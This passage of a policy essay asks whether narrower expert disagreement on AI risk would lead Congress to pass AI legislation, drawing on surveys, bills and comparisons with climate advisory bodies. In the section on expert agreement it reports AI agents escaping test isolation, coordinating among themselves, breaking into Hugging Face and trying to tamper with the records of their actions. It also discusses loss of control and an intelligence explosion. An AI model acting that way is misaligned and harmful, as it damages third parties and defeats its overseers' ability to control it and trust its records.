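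The committee had also become a target. The IEA's *The Climate Change Committee is no longer just an advisory body* (2021) relays a complaint that the committee was "acting like an eco-activist NGO". If a party no longer shares the goal, it will see an advisory body as an opponent when that body reports every year on how far ministers have fallen short.

The Act's design still mattered in 2026 because it forced a decision. The Act fixed the deadline, so no disaster or campaign was needed to put emissions on the agenda. MPs had hardly noticed the previous deadline. According to ECIU's *Analysis*, the sixth budget, set under a Conservative government in 2021, went through a small committee without a full Commons debate. Repeal also requires a new act. Andrew Bowie, a Conservative MP, was due to propose one on 2 September 2026, but the Liberal Democrat MP Heylings wrote in *The Conservatives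 have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy* that his party dropped the motion the night before. She allows that the reason may have been procedural, as Bowie had just joined the opposition front bench.

### Limits of the comparison

Studies of climate advisory bodies mostly look at what happens after a government creates one. In *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates*, Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021) collected every mention of Britain's climate advisory committee in Parliament from 2008 to 2018. They found that members of all parties cited it, mostly as a source of trusted information. Their data end before cross-party agreement on climate policy broke down, so the citations may have been a result of that agreement as much as a cause of it.

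ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses* reviewed more than 20 articles and concluded that such bodies are strong assets for governments that want more ambitious climate policy. But those governments are also more likely to set one up. Dudley (2023) noted in her doctoral thesis that over 40 countries had advisory bodies but researchers knew very little about their influence on policy.

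Britain, Norway and Germany differ in their party systems as well as in how they bring science into legislation, and a comparison of three countries cannot show which difference produces the result. Norway and Germany elect their parliaments by proportional representation, so governments there usually need the votes of several parties, and a commission on which those parties or their allies sit is a convenient place to find a majority. A British government with a majority can pass laws without such a commission. The three countries also differ in wealth, energy supply and much else.

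Countries that copied the British design are a better test. New Zealand passed its version almost unanimously in 2019 and created a Climate Change Commission. A coalition that included the farmers' traditional party took office in 2023. In December 2024 the commission advised a stricter target for methane, most of which comes from livestock, but in October 2025 the government announced a weaker target instead.

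## AI legislation and expert disagreement about risk

Climate scientists had mostly agreed on the cause of warming before British and American politicians split over it by party. AI researchers are much further apart. Their estimates of how dangerous advanced AI could become differ more than a hundredfold. Some people who want Congress to regulate AI hope that narrowing this gap would lead to a law.

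### The hope and its critics

The hope that expert consensus will move legislators on AI assumes that they have held back because experts disagree and would act if experts agreed more. The best-known attempt to establish what AI researchers agree on is the International AI Safety Report, which governments set up after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and roughly a hundred experts contribute. People often compare it to the IPCC's reviews because it summarises the research and leaves policy choices to governments.

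*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 22 people with opposing views to find out why they disagreed. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent in the worried group and 0.12 percent in the sceptical one. Neither group's estimate changed much during the project. The researchers also asked which events before 2030 would change the participants' minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

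Neither research team claims that expert agreement would be enough to pass a law. But if experts find it this hard to agree on the probability of catastrophe, it matters whether legislators need them to agree.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, and they doubt that anyone can calculate a useful probability of catastrophe. They want governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever side of the debate over AI risk turns out to be right.

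In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that requiring a high standard of proof before regulating AI leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study, and that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They think the first AI laws should make it easier to find and study the risks.

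The vote model shows when the size of the disagreement matters. Suppose a legislator values preventing an AI catastrophe at 10,000, her voters and party are neutral, and each remedy in the table would eliminate the risk. The value and the costs are arbitrary, but the two probabilities come from the institute's groups.

| Remedy | Cost | p she needs for a yes | Her vote if she believes the sceptics (0.12%) | Her vote if she believes the worried group (20%) |
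|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make companies report incidents | 5 | above 0.05% | Yes | Yes |
| Require an independent test before release | 100 | above 1% | No | Yes |
| Stop advanced AI development | 3,000 | above 30% | No | No |

In this example, less disagreement among experts could change the legislator's vote only on the independent test. The result also depends on how well each remedy works. If incident reports removed only a tenth of the risk, she would need a probability above 0.5 percent to justify them, and the sceptics' estimate would no longer be high enough. She might vote for them anyway, because they also help against hacking and fraud, which the sceptics take seriously.

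### What AI experts agreed on in late 2026

Experts agreed most about harms that had already happened. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation. Instead they coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The attack made it hard to deny that AI agents can act outside the limits their developers set, but experts still disputed whether future systems could permanently escape human control.

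*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that 78 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control.

A much larger survey seems to point the other way. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. Only 3 percent named existential risk, compared with 11 percent for malicious use and 9 percent for misinformation. Eighty-seven percent thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI much as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

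The two results are compatible, because a researcher can worry most about fraud, which she expects daily, and still think a catastrophe is possible. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median respondent gave AI a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction or something similarly severe. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability hides how uncertain researchers are. Their own results date from mid-2024, two years before the Hugging Face attack, and about 4 percent of the researchers they invited took part. An advocate on either side could quote one of these figures accurately and still mislead a legislator about the consensus.

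The most prominent joint statement on the size of the risk is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), which examines whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months. Its 22 authors include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, and senior scientists from AI companies. According to the Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (InfoCom, 2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft signed in a personal capacity.

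The argument depends partly on r, the returns to research effort. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but each further improvement takes more work to find. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1, because the growth in the workforce outweighs the rising difficulty, and fades if r is below 1. Estimates from past data on three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation.

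Chan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce such an acceleration if experiments need ever more computing power as models grow, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they do. So the paper's coauthors agree that the possibility deserves preparation, which is a much weaker claim than that it will happen.

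Yann LeCun, who shared the same Turing Award, took no part in the paper, as HotNews.ro reports in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. His absence proves little by itself, but he has long dismissed fears that AI will wipe people out.

| | Broad agreement | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | People misuse AI, and agents sometimes act outside their limits | Whether advanced systems could permanently escape control |
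| Size | Cyberattacks, misinformation and job losses deserve attention | Whether the chance of catastrophe is tiny or large, and whether progress will suddenly accelerate |
| Remedy | More regulation of some kind, and more information from companies | Compulsory audits, limits on the speed of development, and pauses |

Experts broadly agree on remedies, but the agreement is shallow. A Pew survey of 1,013 AI experts found that they, like the public, wanted more regulation. Chan and colleagues want governments to get more information from the companies, as do Narayanan and Kapoor and Casper's team. But the 22 authors mostly say that policymakers "should consider" specific measures, such as limits on how fast capabilities may grow.

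### Laws, incidents and an election

State legislatures have passed AI laws while experts still disagree about the risks. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most had little to do with catastrophic risk. But California's law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar law that December.

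States have also scaled back AI legislation. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 with one based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

Much of Congress's work on AI has concerned whether to override state laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from that year's reconciliation bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Three proposals then drew most of the attention to AI safety in Congress.

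| Bill and sponsors | Main provisions | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Safety plans, incident reports and audits for the largest developers; states could not add rules of their own in these areas for three years | Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte |
| AI testing bill, Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Energy Department programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Sponsors asked for a vote in September; none held |
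| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban on AI that surpasses people in most fields; pause on advanced development until a new department writes safety rules | In committee in both chambers |

Obernolte and Trahan released a draft bill in June, and a safety group immediately criticised it as too weak, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. They introduced the bill on 23 July, less than two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Sanders and Casar introduced theirs on 23 and 24 September. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, people who recklessly broke some of the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, according to The Standard.

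On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the industry must slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day. Two days later Trump called the warnings a "hoax". At the end of the month Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord that relies on voluntary measures, including internal and external safety auditors.

In November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). But in early December members of Congress still had not agreed which ideas belonged in a final bill, or whether it should override state laws (AP, *Beyond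 Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

### What legislators said was in the way

Reporters asked many members of Congress about AI in the week after Amodei's statement. The answers in the table come mainly from Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The last column is an untested judgement based on the evidence about persuasion and party pressure.

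| Obstacle | Example | Would narrower expert disagreement help? |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the risk | House Speaker Mike Johnson called industry fears that AI would wipe out humanity overstated | Somewhat |
| Overriding state law | Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, opposes it if the federal standard is too weak | No |
| Competition with China | Johnson said a moratorium would cost America its "edge to China" | Little |
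| Presidential opposition | Trump said a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed | Little |
| No agreed bill | Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, asked whether his committee could get a bipartisan agreement | Yes, if experts agreed on a remedy |

Some Republicans doubt the risk, but others do not. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to their leaders that recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to begin by regulating itself. Like the Republican senators who accepted a human role in climate change, he could accept the problem without supporting the remedy.

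Johnson raised his doubts together with his worry about China. Even if experts persuaded him that the risk was large, he could still fear that China would build the same systems first. He would then have a reason to want an international deal as well as a domestic law. Experts could help by agreeing on ways to check whether another country was complying, methods that Chan and colleagues want governments to work on.

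The dispute over state law divides people who already agree that AI needs rules. At a panel in December, an industry lobbyist, a privacy advocate and Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia all said that AI needed more oversight, but they disagreed about which government should provide it. Fiefia argued against the three-year limit on new state rules, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Better estimates of r would not settle which government should regulate AI.

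### Telling people what AI experts think

There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers told legislators what share of AI experts hold a particular view about AI risk and then measured whether the legislators' own views changed. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that researchers have seldom studied politicians' views of AI.

The closest experiment tested expert information but not a message about expert consensus. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices received facts about AI policy, some a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software, and others only background on the think tank. The facts raised engagement by 28 percent and the stories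 by 34 percent.

According to The Living Library, the experiment counted clicking on the fact sheet or story, or signing up for or attending a webinar, as engagement. It therefore shows that expert information can get an office's attention, and that a story does so about as well, but it did not measure votes. Schiff and Schiff also found that ethical arguments worked as well as economic ones, and they write in LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) that this was true in both parties.

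*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments that tested consensus messages about AI's benefits on the public. Hearing about a scientific consensus raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree, which made them more hopeful and more supportive of AI research. This indirect effect on support resembles the gateway belief model from climate research. A message that most experts fear AI could work differently, particularly if listeners can find a famous scientist who disagrees.

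*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers from 89 people before and after a talk on AI risk at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among those who knew little about the topic, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20 percent lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and there was no comparison group, so the study mainly shows that newcomers are easier to persuade than people who already have a view.

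### Colleagues, official numbers, voters and shocks

If members follow specialist colleagues, Obernolte and Trahan were well placed to influence Congress. Obernolte is a Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and when he and a Democrat both supported a bill, members of each party could infer that someone they trusted had checked it. Trahan's November rewrite would instead leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not accepted the changes. The two disagree more about who should regulate AI than about whether it is dangerous.

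A new House caucus on AI safety could supply other specialists. More than two dozen members from both parties have joined, and its leaders include the Republican Nathaniel Moran. Less disagreement among experts could help the caucus, although the two parties rarely cite the same computer science research. The caucus has little time to establish itself before the parties' positions harden. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff study how American AI policymaking became partisan after at first appearing bipartisan.

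Congress has no rule that forces it to respond to an estimate of AI risk, as it must sometimes respond to a budget score. The trade group's chief economist has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. His estimate has no procedural force unless the Congressional Budget Office accepts something like it.

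Voters already lean towards regulation. In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". A year earlier the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development. Majorities this large could hardly grow much if experts disagreed less.

The concerns that motivate voters also differ from the ones experts dispute most. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 people in which existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the strongest. In an earlier poll described in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 percent agreed and 26 percent disagreed with a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.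 The most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems mattered more.

In November 2026, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which people blame for higher electricity bills. That month the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill that includes protections for electricity customers. Senators could act on this part of the AI debate without having a view about superintelligence.

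The remaining route to legislation is a sudden event. Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc 2026, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*). The Hugging Face attack got members' attention, and Hawley and Blumenthal used it to demand a vote. But it left no victims whom voters could see on television, and Congress had passed no AI safety law by early December. The attack could still lead to one, since the oil spill law of 1990 passed almost 17 months after the spill.

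Another shock, a New York Times report in late October, had more effect on what Congress was about to do. It described links between the chip maker Nvidia and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. According to Lau and colleagues, Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, both supported adding limits on chip sales to China to the annual defence bill. Fear of China, which had been an argument against regulating AI companies, became a reason to restrict one, and neither argument depended on experts agreeing about AI risk.

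### The optimists' best reply

People who want to narrow the disagreement among experts can accept most of this and still defend the effort. Expert agreement may not create a majority, but it could determine what a majority enacts and deprive opponents of an excuse. California is the best example in support of their view.

In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while LeCun and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and asked Li and other experts to advise him. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency from companies and a system for reporting incidents. Three months later Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, which required both.

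The governor, the sponsor and the party in control were the same both times, so the change in expert advice is a plausible reason for the different result, though not the only one. The second bill required much less of companies, and Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom also chose the experts himself, perhaps because he wanted a bill he could sign. The experts agreed on a modest remedy without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe was, as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

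Something similar may be happening to the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Chan and colleagues had asked for reporting and outside auditors on this subject two months earlier. There is no evidence that she took the idea from them, and members and advocates were already discussing it. If she did, the experts influenced the bill's text as it was losing its Republican co-author.

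Optimists can also point to the company scientists who signed. Like the manufacturer's toxicologist in the solvent example, they seemed to speak against their employers' interest. Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never seen an industry ask for regulation like this. A suspicious legislator can reply that established companies may want rules that burden smaller rivals. Trump drew the opposite conclusion from Emanuel and called the fears of AI a "sick conspiracy".

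The party balance in the new Congress limits what expert agreement could achieve soon. If all 56 Senate Democrats voted together, they would need four Republicans to end debate on most bills. A narrow law on incident reporting might win those four, particularly if Hawley and other specialists supported it. To override a veto, Democrats would need eleven Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to defy a president of their own party, whose term runs until January 2029.
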